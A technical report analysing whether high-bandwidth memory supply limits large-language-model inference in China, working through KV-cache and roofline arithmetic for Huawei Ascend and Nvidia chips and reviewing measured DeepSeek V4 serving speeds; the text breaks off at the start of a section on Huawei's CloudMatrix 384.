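# High-bandwidth memory supply as the limit on Chinese large-model inference

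## How a language model is served and what high-bandwidth memory does

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast memory made by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and placing the stack right beside a processor. Nearly every accelerator (a processor package for AI work) that runs large language models in data centres uses it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of the world's supply. In December 2024, the United States restricted HBM sales to China.

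Chinese companies therefore have to find this memory elsewhere or use less of it. The research organisation Epoch AI considers HBM the binding constraint on Huawei's near-term production of AI chips, meaning that more HBM would raise output while more of the other inputs would not. Whether HBM also limits inference, the running of trained models for users, depends on how a server uses its memory while generating an answer.

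### One request, from prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. Its weights, the numbers set during training, must be loaded into the accelerator's memory before it can run. Meta's open model LLaMA-3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). A single Nvidia H100 cannot hold that much, so a server splits the model across several accelerators.

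Suppose a user sends this model a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. In the first stage, called prefill, the server processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each weight it reads from memory for thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic units stay busy and the speed of calculation usually determines how long prefill takes. Prefill produces the first token of the answer. At every layer, the model also computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it uses to relate later tokens to that one. Keys and values don't change, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

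Patel and Singh give the size of this cache in bytes as

2 × L × h × d × n × 2

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the mechanism that looks back at earlier tokens), d the length of each key or value, and n the number of tokens so far. The first 2 counts the key and the value; the last is the two bytes per number. LLaMA-3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a length of 128, which comes to about 0.33 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for this user's prompt. The older GPT-3 gives every head its own keys and values, and would need 19.3 GB for a prompt of the same length.

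In the next stage, decode, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the server cannot generate them in parallel. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI hardware, describes most of decode as repeatedly loading the weights and the cached keys and values from HBM. For our single user, the server moves about 141 GB to produce one token, then the same data plus another third of a megabyte to produce the next. According to *FengHuang* (2025), decode moves roughly 100 times as much data per calculation as prefill does for Qwen3, a Chinese open model.

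No operator could afford to serve users one at a time at that rate. All users share the same weights, so a server decodes many requests together as a batch and reads the weights once per step for all of them. With 32 users of LLaMA-3 70B, each about 4,000 tokens into a conversation, a step reads 140 GB of weights and 43 GB of caches and yields 32 tokens. The data read per token falls from 141 GB to a little under 6 GB. Ji's *The Life of a Request Inside vLLM* describes how a popular serving program adds new requests to the batch while others are still running and frees the cache of each one that finishes.

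Batching has a limit because each request needs its own cache. If those 32 conversations grew to 128,000 tokens each, their caches would take up about 1.4 TB, ten times as much memory as the weights, and the server would have to read all of it at every step. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025), a chip-design study, compared batches of 1 to 64 requests on three models and found that larger batches consistently made better use of the arithmetic units but needed more memory.

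Memory capacity (in GB) sets how many requests can share a step, and memory bandwidth (in TB/s) sets how long the step takes. A chip can run short of either. Decode is generally memory-bound in ordinary serving, but not under all conditions. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, reports that decode becomes more sensitive to computing power as batches grow, and that its own decode chip fell behind a modelled H100 at a batch size of 256.

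Two other common industry practices matter for China. Operators often run prefill and decode on different servers, which lets them keep the fastest memory for the stage that needs it (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Many recent models, including China's DeepSeek-V3 with its 256 "experts", also send each token through only a small part of the network. This reduces calculation but not the memory capacity required, since the server must keep every expert in memory in case the next token needs it.

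### Why stacked memory is faster

An HBM stack usually contains 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of a base die, which handles traffic between the stack and the processor. Through-silicon vias, tiny vertical connections through the silicon, join the layers. The packaging firm then places several stacks beside the processor's logic die on an interposer, a flat piece of silicon with dense wiring. In *High-Bandwidth Memory*, Grunewald and Akula (2026) trace the design to work by AMD and SK Hynix, which produced the first HBM chip in December 2013. They also stress that memory makers manufacture HBM separately from the processor, and that the two are joined only at packaging. Governments can therefore restrict HBM stacks separately from processors, and buyers can stockpile them.

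HBM's speed comes mostly from its number of wires. Ma and Patterson compare an HBM4 stack with a module of DDR5, the usual server DRAM, and a module of LPDDR5, the low-power kind found in phones, all running at 6.4 gigabits per second on each wire. Each module delivers 51 GB/s, which at that speed implies 64 data wires. The HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, so it delivers 1,638 GB/s, 32 times as much. Thousands of wires to each memory chip can fit on an interposer, where the distances are short, but not across a circuit board.

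One could try to make up the difference with 32 LPDDR5 modules. On Ma and Patterson's figures, they would draw 96 watts and hold 512 GB, compared with 40 watts and 48 GB for the stack. Getting the data to the processor is harder than storing it, because the connections have to enter along the edges of the logic die, which have limited length. Memory on the logic die itself (SRAM) doesn't need these connections, and the chip companies Cerebras and Groq built products around it, but language models outgrew its capacity and both companies later had to add external DRAM.

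Ma and Patterson also tabulate the generations of HBM:

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack | Largest capacity per stack | Nvidia chip that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 0.31 TB/s | 8 GB | V100 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 0.46 TB/s | 24 GB | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 0.82 TB/s | 24 GB | H100 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1.25 TB/s | 48 GB | B100 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2.05 TB/s | 64 GB | R100 (Rubin) |

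The capacities are maximums, and the stacks on sale often hold less. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* gives 16 GB as typical of early HBM3, and Siemens (2026) lists HBM3E at 24 GB with 8 dies and 36 GB with 12. The HBM4 bandwidth figure is now too low, because Epoch AI puts Nvidia's Rubin at 22 TB/s, or 2.75 TB/s for each of its eight stacks.

### The accelerators

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and most of the evidence concerns its Ascend line. The Ascend 910C, the line's main product in 2025, reads its memory at 3.2 TB/s, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Its 128 GB of memory matches the capacity of eight 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, the type that Epoch AI believes made up most of Huawei's stockpile.

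The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), then Huawei's rotating chairman, presented the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. Lockwood, working from Huawei's white paper, lists the 950DT with either 144 GB or 96 GB of memory, both at 4 TB/s. The list also includes the full 950PR and a cut-down version with 112 GB at 1.4 TB/s.

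| Accelerator | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Time to read the whole memory once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 40 ms |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 80 ms |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 or 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 36 or 24 ms |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 36 ms |

The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth. This is the minimum time for a decode step if the chip's memory is full of weights and caches and the step has to read all of it. (A mixture-of-experts model can take less time because it skips the weights it does not use.) By this measure the 950DT is comparable to Nvidia's chips, while the 950PR takes more than twice as long as a B300. But Epoch AI credits the 950DT with only about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 and less than a sixth of a B300's, so comparisons of Chinese and American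 chips can give very different results depending on whether they use arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth.

Huawei calls the memory on both versions HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies for the short connections that HBM requires.

### Who makes it

SK Hynix took 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the shares add to 101% because of rounding), according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, in the Korean outlet iNews24.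 Bernstein based its estimates on regional export statistics, so they are rougher than Counterpoint's figures.

The contest between the two Korean firms changes little for China. The small share of HBM made outside the three companies matters more. Revenue is a poor measure of that share because newer generations sell at higher prices. Grunewald and Akula use wafers instead, and put the three companies' share of HBM production at 97%.

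China has a large maker of ordinary DRAM, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). It took 9% of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). CXMT therefore has plenty of DRAM to stack, but Ma and Patterson note that manufacturing and packaging get harder as the number of dies in a stack rises.

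### The claim as a chain

The case that HBM supply limits Chinese inference has five links, and each answers to a different kind of evidence.

1. Memory limits decode. Arithmetic can show how many bytes a token costs and how fast a chip can supply them. Measurements on working Chinese servers can show whether real systems come anywhere near that limit, or lose their time to software and networking first.

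2. Only HBM supplies enough of that memory. Experiments that shrink the weights or the cache bear on this, as do chips that manage without HBM. There is at least one awkward case outside China: Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 reaches 1.6 TB/s, the same as the 950PR, with the graphics memory GDDR7.

3. China cannot get foreign HBM. The text of the US rule settles what sellers may legally ship, while trade records and teardowns of finished chips show what arrived regardless. Loose stacks are also only one route. Grunewald and Akula point out that the December 2024 controls left alone HBM already packaged into an AI chip, and that Washington has since decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200.

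4. The stockpile runs out. Here the evidence is a count of the stacks that Chinese firms bought before the rule took effect, less those in the accelerators they have built since. Epoch AI's model has Huawei using up the last of its share in 2026.

5. Chinese factories make too little to replace it. Reports on CXMT's production and yields (the share of its output that meets specification) bear on this directly, and supply models turn those reports into numbers of accelerators.

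Even if all five hold, they establish only a limit on how many new accelerators China can build, which is what Epoch AI set out to estimate. Inference also runs on chips Chinese companies already own and any they can still import. Prices, import figures and the limits Chinese AI services place on users come closer to measuring the shortage, but they don't show what caused it, since a lack of logic dies or electricity would raise prices and cut off users in much the same way.

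## Why generating tokens is limited by memory: the arithmetic

A few divisions can test the first link in that chain, that memory limits decode. The inputs are a chip's advertised arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity, plus the dimensions of the model. The results are best cases, because no real server reaches its advertised speeds or avoids delays from software and networking. They still show the minimum time a step can take. If the memory needs 78 milliseconds to deliver the data for one step, better programming cannot cut that step to 50 milliseconds unless it reduces the amount of data.

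### The roofline model

An accelerator has two speed limits: how many calculations it can do per second, and how many bytes it can read from memory per second. Which one a program runs into depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations it performs per byte read. The standard way to express this is the roofline model, which Patel and Singh write as

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

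where P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B its memory bandwidth and I the arithmetic intensity of the program. On a graph, speed rises in a straight line with intensity until it reaches P, then stays flat, like the outline of a roof. The crossover is at I = P / B. Below it, the program is waiting for memory, and faster arithmetic units would not help. Above it, the program is waiting for arithmetic, and faster memory would not help.

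Xu announced both versions of the Ascend 950 with 1 PFLOPS (a quadrillion calculations per second) at 8-bit precision. The 950DT reads memory at 4 TB/s, which puts its crossover at 250 calculations per byte. The 950PR reads at only 1.6 TB/s, so its crossover is at 625. A program therefore has to do 2.5 times as many calculations per byte to reach full arithmetic speed on the 950PR as on the 950DT.

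The chips in Huawei's product listings are slightly slower at arithmetic than the ones it announced. Huawei lists the Atlas 650E, a server with eight 950DTs, at 6.43 PFLOPS for 8-bit arithmetic. That is 0.80 PFLOPS per chip, which puts the crossover at about 200 calculations per byte. Huawei's figure for the chips in its 64-chip Atlas 950 cabinet is 0.92 PFLOPS each, which gives a crossover of 230. Both products run 16-bit arithmetic at slightly more than half their 8-bit speed, so the 16-bit example below assumes 0.5 PFLOPS per chip. At that speed, the crossover is 125 on the 950DT and about 310 on the 950PR.

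*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Tejinder Singh, 2026) puts the 16-bit crossover of Nvidia's H100 at 295. The 950DT has more bandwidth and about half the arithmetic speed, so arithmetic becomes the limit at a much lower value. This matters for the Chinese case because most of the literature on memory limits is about Nvidia chips.

### Why batching helps with weights but not with caches

A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes. To generate one token, the chip multiplies a number by that weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two calculations. A server with a single user therefore does one calculation per byte of weights. The 950DT needs 125 per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so they would be idle more than 99% of the time.

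When a chip processes a batch of b requests, it reads each two-byte weight once and uses it for b tokens, so it does b calculations per byte read. Reading weights stops being the bottleneck at about 125 requests on the 950DT and about 310 on the 950PR. Storing the weights at 8 bits doesn't change these batch sizes, because it halves the bytes to read but also doubles the arithmetic speed.

In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) derives the same batch size for a model with short contexts and shows that an operator with enough users should aim for it, because smaller batches leave arithmetic capacity unused and larger ones slow down every user without making tokens cheaper. If weights were all the server had to read, memory would be a problem only for operators with too few users to fill a batch of that size.

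This argument does not hold for the key-value cache. Each request has its own cache, so doubling the number of requests doubles both the bytes read and the calculations, and the number of calculations per byte stays the same. (Requests that begin with the same text can share that part of the cache, but their contents soon diverge.) The ratio depends on the design of the model. LLaMA-3 70B has 64 query heads, which look up earlier tokens, and 8 key-value heads, so eight query heads use each stored number. At two calculations per use and two bytes per number, that is 8 calculations per byte, whatever the size of the batch. Both Ascend chips need many times more calculations per byte to keep their processors fully used.

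DeepSeek's models are the main exception. They store one compressed vector per token at each layer and use it for all 128 query heads, so the same kind of count gives roughly 240 calculations per byte.

Singh calculates the context length at which a model with an ordinary cache reads as much data from its caches as from its weights. For LLaMA-3 70B, this length is about 427,000 tokens with one request, 13,400 with 32 requests, and 1,700 with 256. It is inversely proportional to the batch size. Operators usually add requests to get more out of each read of the weights, but every request also adds a cache, and batching doesn't reduce the reading that caches require. At 128,000 tokens, Singh calculates that the whole decode step performs at most 11.3 calculations per byte, however large the batch.

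### A 70-billion-parameter model on eight chips

This example again uses LLaMA-3 70B at 16 bits, with 140 GB of weights and 0.33 MB of cache per token, on a server with eight 950DTs. A request with 128k (131,072) tokens has a cache of about 43 GB.

At the announced 144 GB per chip, the server has 1,152 GB of memory. The weights leave 1,012 GB for caches, enough for 23 requests. A server with eight 950PRs has similar capacity, with 1,024 GB of memory and room for 20 requests.

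The difference appears when they start generating. A decode step has to read all the weights once and every cache once, so

step time ≥ (weights + all caches) / total bandwidth

In each step, the 950DTs read 1,128 GB from memory at 32 TB/s, which takes 35 milliseconds. The 950PRs read 999 GB at 12.8 TB/s, which takes 78 milliseconds. Each step gives each user one token, so each user gets at most 28 tokens per second on the 950DTs and at most 13 on the 950PRs.

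Generating one token takes 140 billion calculations for the weights and another 344 billion for attention over the 131,072 earlier tokens. For 23 requests, the total is 11 trillion calculations, which eight chips at 0.5 PFLOPS each finish in under 3 milliseconds. They spend the other 32 milliseconds waiting for data from memory. Faster arithmetic would therefore not increase output, but doubling the memory bandwidth would double it.

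Now shorten the requests to 4k tokens (4,096), with caches of 1.3 GB each. The servers can hold far more of them, and fill up again:

| Server | Tokens per request | Requests that fit | Time to read memory | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 950DTs | 131,072 | 23 | 35 ms | 3 ms | 650 |
| Eight 950PRs | 131,072 | 20 | 78 ms | 2 ms | 260 |
| Eight 950DTs | 4,096 | 753 | 36 ms | 28 ms | 20,900 |
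| Eight 950PRs | 4,096 | 658 | 80 ms | 25 ms | 8,200 |

The reading time barely changes, because a full memory takes the same time to read whether it holds a few long conversations or hundreds of short ones. The arithmetic time rises about tenfold, because each step now applies the weights to hundreds of tokens. On the 950PRs, reading memory still takes three times as long as the arithmetic. On the 950DTs the two times are close, and faster memory could raise output by at most 27% before arithmetic became the limit.

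Both chips also come in versions with less memory, which hold fewer requests. The Atlas 650E uses the 96 GB version of the 950DT, which leaves room for 14 of the long requests, and each step takes at least 23 milliseconds. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) describes a card that uses the 112 GB version of the 950PR. Eight of these cards could hold 17 long requests and would need 78 milliseconds per step.

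All these times leave out communication between the eight chips, which each hold a slice of the model and have to combine their partial results. Erdil estimates four exchanges per layer, each taking about 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) for N chips on Nvidia hardware. For 80 layers and eight chips, this adds 1.2 milliseconds per step. Erdil assumes a delay of about 1 microsecond between neighbouring chips, while Xu gives 2.1 microseconds for Huawei's links between cabinets. Even if communication took twice as long as Erdil estimates, it would add only about 7% to the 35-millisecond step. It matters more for a lone user with a short prompt, whose step could otherwise take as little as 4.4 milliseconds.

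Erdil compared a version of this calculation, with communication included, against the speeds and prices of companies that rent out Llama 3 models on Nvidia hardware. The fastest companies appeared to be within a factor of two of the predicted maximum speed. That is decent agreement for such a simple model, but those companies were running mature software on Nvidia chips. Measurements on Ascend servers are needed to determine how much of the theoretical speed Huawei's customers get.

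### Mixture-of-experts models

LLaMA-3 70B is a dense model, meaning that every token uses every weight. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to only 8 of the 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. With only a single user, the server therefore has to read just 8/256 of the expert weights, or about 3%, for each token.

The saving shrinks as the batch grows, because different tokens go to different experts. Suppose each token picks k of E experts at random. The chance that it skips a particular expert is 1 − k/E, and the chance that all B tokens in the batch skip it is (1 − k/E)^B. The share of experts that the server has to read is therefore

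1 − (1 − k/E)^B

Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues (2026), in *XShare*, apply this formula to DeepSeek-R1. It predicts about 57 experts for a batch of 8 and 163 for a batch of 32, close to what they observed. Extending the calculation gives:

| Requests in the batch | Experts read, out of 256 | Share of experts read | Average tokens per expert read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3% | 1 |
| 8 | 57 | 22% | 1.1 |
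| 32 | 163 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 128 | 252 | 98% | 4 |
| 4,000 | 256 | 100% | 125 |

The last column matters most for the memory limit. In a dense model, a batch of 128 requests uses every weight 128 times per read, enough to reach the 950DT's crossover. In DeepSeek-R1, the same batch reads nearly every expert but uses each one only about four times. Reaching the 950DT's crossover of 125 uses takes a batch of about 4,000 requests, and reaching the 950PR's takes about 10,000. Sending each token to only a few experts cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 32, but with a large batch it barely reduces the reading, so mixture-of-experts models depend on memory bandwidth even more than dense ones do.

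Some serving techniques can make this worse. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. With three guesses per request, 8 requests put 32 tokens through the large model at once, and the server has to read the experts for all of them. Vankov and colleagues found that consecutive tokens of one request share experts two to three times as much as unrelated tokens do, so the server reads fewer experts than the formula predicts.

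*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) models the time an expert layer takes as the sum of a memory part, proportional to the number of different experts in use, and an arithmetic part, proportional to B × k. When each expert has only a few tokens to process, the memory part dominates, so using fewer experts should cut the time almost in proportion.

*Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) found that weight bytes alone do not predict step time well at a batch size of one. It divided the time of an ordinary decode step by the time of a step that checks several guessed tokens, so a ratio of 1 means the extra tokens add no time. A prediction based only on weight bytes was too low by 0.06 for Mixtral, which has large experts, and by 0.37 for Qwen3-235B, which has small ones. Reading additional experts slowed the chips less than expected, so something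 else must have been taking up a good part of the step. The result concerns a single request, and a busy server has hundreds. Still, it is a reason to treat the step-time formula as a minimum rather than a forecast, especially for the models with many small experts that Chinese developers favour.

### Capacity and bandwidth are separate limits

Capacity and bandwidth shortages have different effects, as the 950DT's two memory sizes show. Going from 144 GB to 96 GB per chip cuts memory by a third and, for LLaMA-3 70B at 128k tokens, cuts the number of users by more than a third. Yet total output falls only from about 650 to 600 tokens per second, because with fewer caches to read, each step is shorter and the remaining users get their tokens faster.

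When the memory is full, the general rule is

tokens per second = (bandwidth / cache per request) × (1 − weights / capacity)

as long as memory is the limit. Output is proportional to bandwidth. Capacity only matters through the share of it that the weights take up. In this example the weights take up 12% of the larger memory and 18% of the smaller one, so there isn't much to gain from adding more.

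When the weights nearly fill a chip's memory, the remaining space limits how many requests it can serve at once. *FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3-32B on a single 80 GB H100. The weights take up about 64 GB and each 8k-token request needs about 2 GB, so the chip can serve at most 8 requests at a time. The paper's tests on a shortened version of the model showed that larger batches would raise throughput a lot while barely slowing each step. The usual solution is to pool chips. Two H100s sharing one copy of the weights have 96 GB left, enough for 48 requests, which is six times as many as one chip can serve.

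DeepSeek-R1 is a more extreme case. *BOOST* (Saxena, Ju et al., 2026) puts its weights at 670 GB and its cache at about 1 GB per user with 32k tokens of context. An Atlas 650E has 768 GB, so after loading the model it has room for only 98 users. Eight 950PRs at the announced 128 GB have room for 354. By the formula above, the 950PRs could produce about 4,400 tokens per second and the 950DTs about 4,100. The 950PRs have slower memory, but they produce slightly more tokens because they have more of it. However, their users would wait 80 milliseconds per token instead of 24, and the advantage disappears once the operator spreads the model over more chips.

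Saxena and colleagues also measured the effects of bandwidth and capacity separately on Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which combines an accelerator with an ordinary processor that has its own memory. The accelerator can read that memory about a tenth as fast as its HBM. They wrote software that reads from both memories at once and tested it on three models. With the batch size held constant, the extra bandwidth reduced the time per token by 4.3%. When they also used the extra space to serve more requests, throughput rose by 31% on average, mostly because of the added capacity.

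China makes plenty of ordinary DRAM, which is somewhat encouraging because a server short of HBM capacity can put some of its data in this slower memory. That works only for a small part of the data, though. If the slower memory's share of the data read at each step exceeds its share of the total memory bandwidth, the HBM sits idle while the accelerator waits for the slower memory.

Memory capacity is also useful between requests. If a user returns with a follow-up question and the server still has the cache from the first one, it can skip most of the prefill. A server short of capacity may have discarded that cache to make room for other users, and it then needs extra arithmetic to process the whole conversation again. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which efficient reuse took up to four times as much memory for caches.

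Bandwidth becomes the tighter limit when users expect fast output. Suppose an operator promises 20 tokens per second to users with 128k-token conversations, so each step can take at most 50 milliseconds. The eight 950DTs can still serve 23 requests, as many as fit in their memory. The eight 950PRs can read only 640 GB in that time, which cuts them from 20 requests to 11 and leaves much of their memory unused. At 100 tokens per second, each step can take at most 10 milliseconds. The 950DTs could then serve 4 users, but the 950PRs could serve none because they need 11 milliseconds just to read the weights.

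Shortages of memory capacity and bandwidth tend to occur together. Li, Bian and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokenStack* that longer contexts and more simultaneous users increase both the amount of cache a server must hold and the amount it must read at each step. Each HBM stack also supplies both capacity and bandwidth, so a chip with fewer stacks has less of both, in the same proportion.

### When computation is the limit instead

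A serious objection to this argument is that a large service has thousands of short requests at any moment, and big batches of them can reach the arithmetic limit before the memory limit. Erdil's simplest model describes this situation.

When requests are short enough, serving many at once makes arithmetic the limit instead of memory. With LLaMA-3 70B, a conversation of 1,024 tokens needs a cache of about a third of a gigabyte. On eight 950DTs, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 174 such conversations at once. Each step then takes 6 milliseconds, and the weights and caches together take up less than 200 GB of the server's 1,152 GB. More users would make each step longer without raising total output above about 28,000 tokens per second, and more or faster HBM wouldn't raise it either.

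The 950PRs can reach the same total, but only with about 1,160 simultaneous requests. Each step then takes 41 milliseconds, so each user gets about 24 tokens per second. The cheap memory is as good as the expensive kind for a busy service with short conversations whose users don't mind that speed.

How short do the requests have to be? Singh's formula for the highest intensity that any batch can reach, applied to this model, comes to

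8 + 427,000 / s

calculations per byte, where s is the average number of tokens per request. Setting this equal to a chip's crossover gives the longest context at which arithmetic could ever be the limit: about 3,650 tokens on the 950DT and 1,400 on the 950PR. Those figures assume an unlimited batch. With the memory that eight chips really have, the limits drop to about 3,200 and 1,200 tokens.

Singh does a similar calculation for the H100, arrives at about 1,400 tokens, and concludes that "Decode is memory bound everywhere that matters". This seems about right for the H100 with an ordinary cache, but it is too strong for the 950DT. A few thousand tokens is a normal length for a chat, and the table above shows that a full 950DT server is already close to its arithmetic limit at 4,096 tokens. Chips with slow logic and fast memory are less exposed to a memory shortage than the Nvidia-based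 literature suggests.

Whether memory or arithmetic limits a mixture-of-experts model depends on how many chips share the work. On a single eight-chip server, a DeepSeek-type model can't come near the batch of 4,000 that its experts need to become limited by arithmetic. The 64-chip Atlas cabinet has 6,144 GB of memory, enough to load DeepSeek-R1 and serve roughly 5,500 simultaneous users with 32k tokens each. At that batch size, the experts pass the 950DT's crossover, and so does attention, because the cache is compressed. In theory, arithmetic would then limit speed even at a fairly long context. This requires thousands of simultaneous users and a very good network, so it is much more practical for DeepSeek or a large cloud company than for a hospital or bank running its own server.

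Wang and colleagues report, however, that context lengths have grown fourfold on average over two years. Singh notes that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, are lengthening requests from thousands of tokens towards hundreds of thousands. Xu made a similar observation about AI agents, although he used it to argue for more computing power in prefill. A coding agent that keeps a large project in its context is similar to the 128k-token example, where arithmetic accounts for less than a tenth of the step.

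Faster memory would hardly speed up prefill. Singh estimates that a 4,096-token prompt gives the server about 4,000 calculations per byte of weights at 16 bits, more than ten times what even the 950PR needs to stay busy. Prefill is also a large part of the work. Using figures that DeepSeek published about its own service, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 764 GPUs handle prefill and 1,051 handle decode. If other Chinese services divide their chips in a similar way, around two-fifths of those chips are doing prefill.

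## Measured speeds on Chinese serving systems

A server that spends most of each step on something other than reading memory would gain little from faster HBM, so it matters how much longer than these minimum times working servers take. Detailed public speed tests of current models on Huawei chips are scarce, and the main one from 2026 is mostly about software problems. Better numbers come from Chinese companies running DeepSeek models on Nvidia chips and from a test that Huawei published in 2025.

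### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend chips

DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices of 64 GB each. The job was to grade tens of thousands of answers from each of 20 other models, so total output mattered more than the speed of any one reply.

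Throughput peaked at about four streams of requests. At six streams, dozens of requests were waiting, each stream ran about five times slower, and total output fell. A shortage of memory bandwidth should make total output level off as requests are added, rather than fall. The server doesn't seem to have been short of memory capacity either, since the weights took up about 300 GB of its 1,024 GB. Yu blames Huawei's library of computing routines and the scheduler. Getting this model and a second one to work also took twelve patches to the Ascend version of the serving program vLLM, and Yu found it safest to turn speculative decoding off.

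Yu calls these measurements coarse. Six streams produced a queue of dozens of requests, so each stream must have carried several. This means "four streams" can't be compared with the batch sizes in the last section. The study covers only one server, and Yu expects later software to fix several of the faults.

A tuning guide from SGLang, another open-source serving program, gives a configuration with a much higher target speed. The configuration splits 16 of Huawei's dual-die cards evenly between prefill and decode, and sends them up to 800 requests at once, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The target is 50 milliseconds per token. If the eight decode cards generated tokens for all 800 requests at that pace, each card would produce 2,000 tokens per second. Real output would be lower, because some of the requests would still be in prefill.

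Memory capacity affects how operators configure these machines. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, a guide from the Chinese cloud software company Alauda, limits sixteen 64 GB cards to 32 simultaneous requests and 200,000 tokens of context. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* limits eight 32 GB cards to 4 requests and 32,768 tokens, even though it shrinks the weights to 4 bits. Alauda may have chosen these settings cautiously.

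DeepSeek has served part of its V4 traffic from Huawei chips since the release, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They analyse a recording of V4-Flash decoding on the Ascend 950DT, in which some communication and calculation run at the same time. This overlap is a sign of competent software, but it doesn't show how many tokens per second the chips produce or how close they come to their memory limit.

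### DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China under earlier US limits on arithmetic speed. It can do 296 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H800, an older export model, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). Its memory is much less restricted, and the 141 GB version reads at about 4.8 TB/s, faster than the 950DT. The H20 is therefore a useful test of how far good memory can make up for slow arithmetic.

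In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), engineers from the Chinese payments company Ant Group report tests of V4-Pro on groups of 32 of these chips. They improved the software in stages, and in the last stage they also stored the expert weights at 4 bits and made part of the cache more compact, which freed memory for more requests. The table gives the highest output they recorded, in tokens per second per chip, with the number of simultaneous requests per chip in brackets.

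| Input length | First version, 8-bit weights | Best version with 8-bit weights | Final version, 4-bit expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 320 (32) | 592 (32) | 703 (32) |
| 64K tokens | 162 (8) | 205 (8) | 600 (32) |
| 1M tokens | 27 (1) | 39 (1) | 177 (4) |

Most of the gain came from better software when inputs were short, and from fitting more requests into memory when they were long. For example, one of the 8-bit versions had a faster method of speculative decoding, but at 64K tokens it could hold only 4 requests per chip instead of 8, and its best output was slightly lower than the first version's. The final version was 1.4 times as fast with the same 4 requests, and the rest of its advantage came from having room for 32.

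In *AscMLA* (2026) tests with 64,000-token inputs and caches stored at 8 bits, cache space ran out at about 140 requests, and new requests had to wait. This is good evidence that memory capacity limits long-context serving on real machines. The paper reports a similar result for Kimi-K2.6, another large Chinese model, on Nvidia software.

Memory bandwidth probably wasn't the main limit on Ant Group's single-user speeds. An eight-chip H20 server generated up to 271 tokens per second, while Nvidia's B300 reached 383.7 in a test by others. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although it has 1.67 times the bandwidth and about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed (at 4 bits, compared with 8 bits on the H20), so arithmetic clearly wasn't the limit. V4-Pro uses only 6 of its 384 experts per layer for each token, so a single request needs a few tens of gigabytes of weights, which eight H20s could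 read in one or two milliseconds. Without speculative decoding, on a 16-chip setup that uses eight chips at a time, a token took about 26 milliseconds, whether the context was 8,000 tokens or a million. Most of the delay must therefore have come from something other than reading weights or caches, probably the fixed time needed to launch many small operations and pass results between chips.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 test

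*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and the AI cloud company SiliconFlow, gives the most detailed speed figures for a Huawei system. The CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910 accelerators and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks. Each accelerator has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, the same layout as the 910C. A network called the Unified Bus lets any chip exchange data directly with any other.

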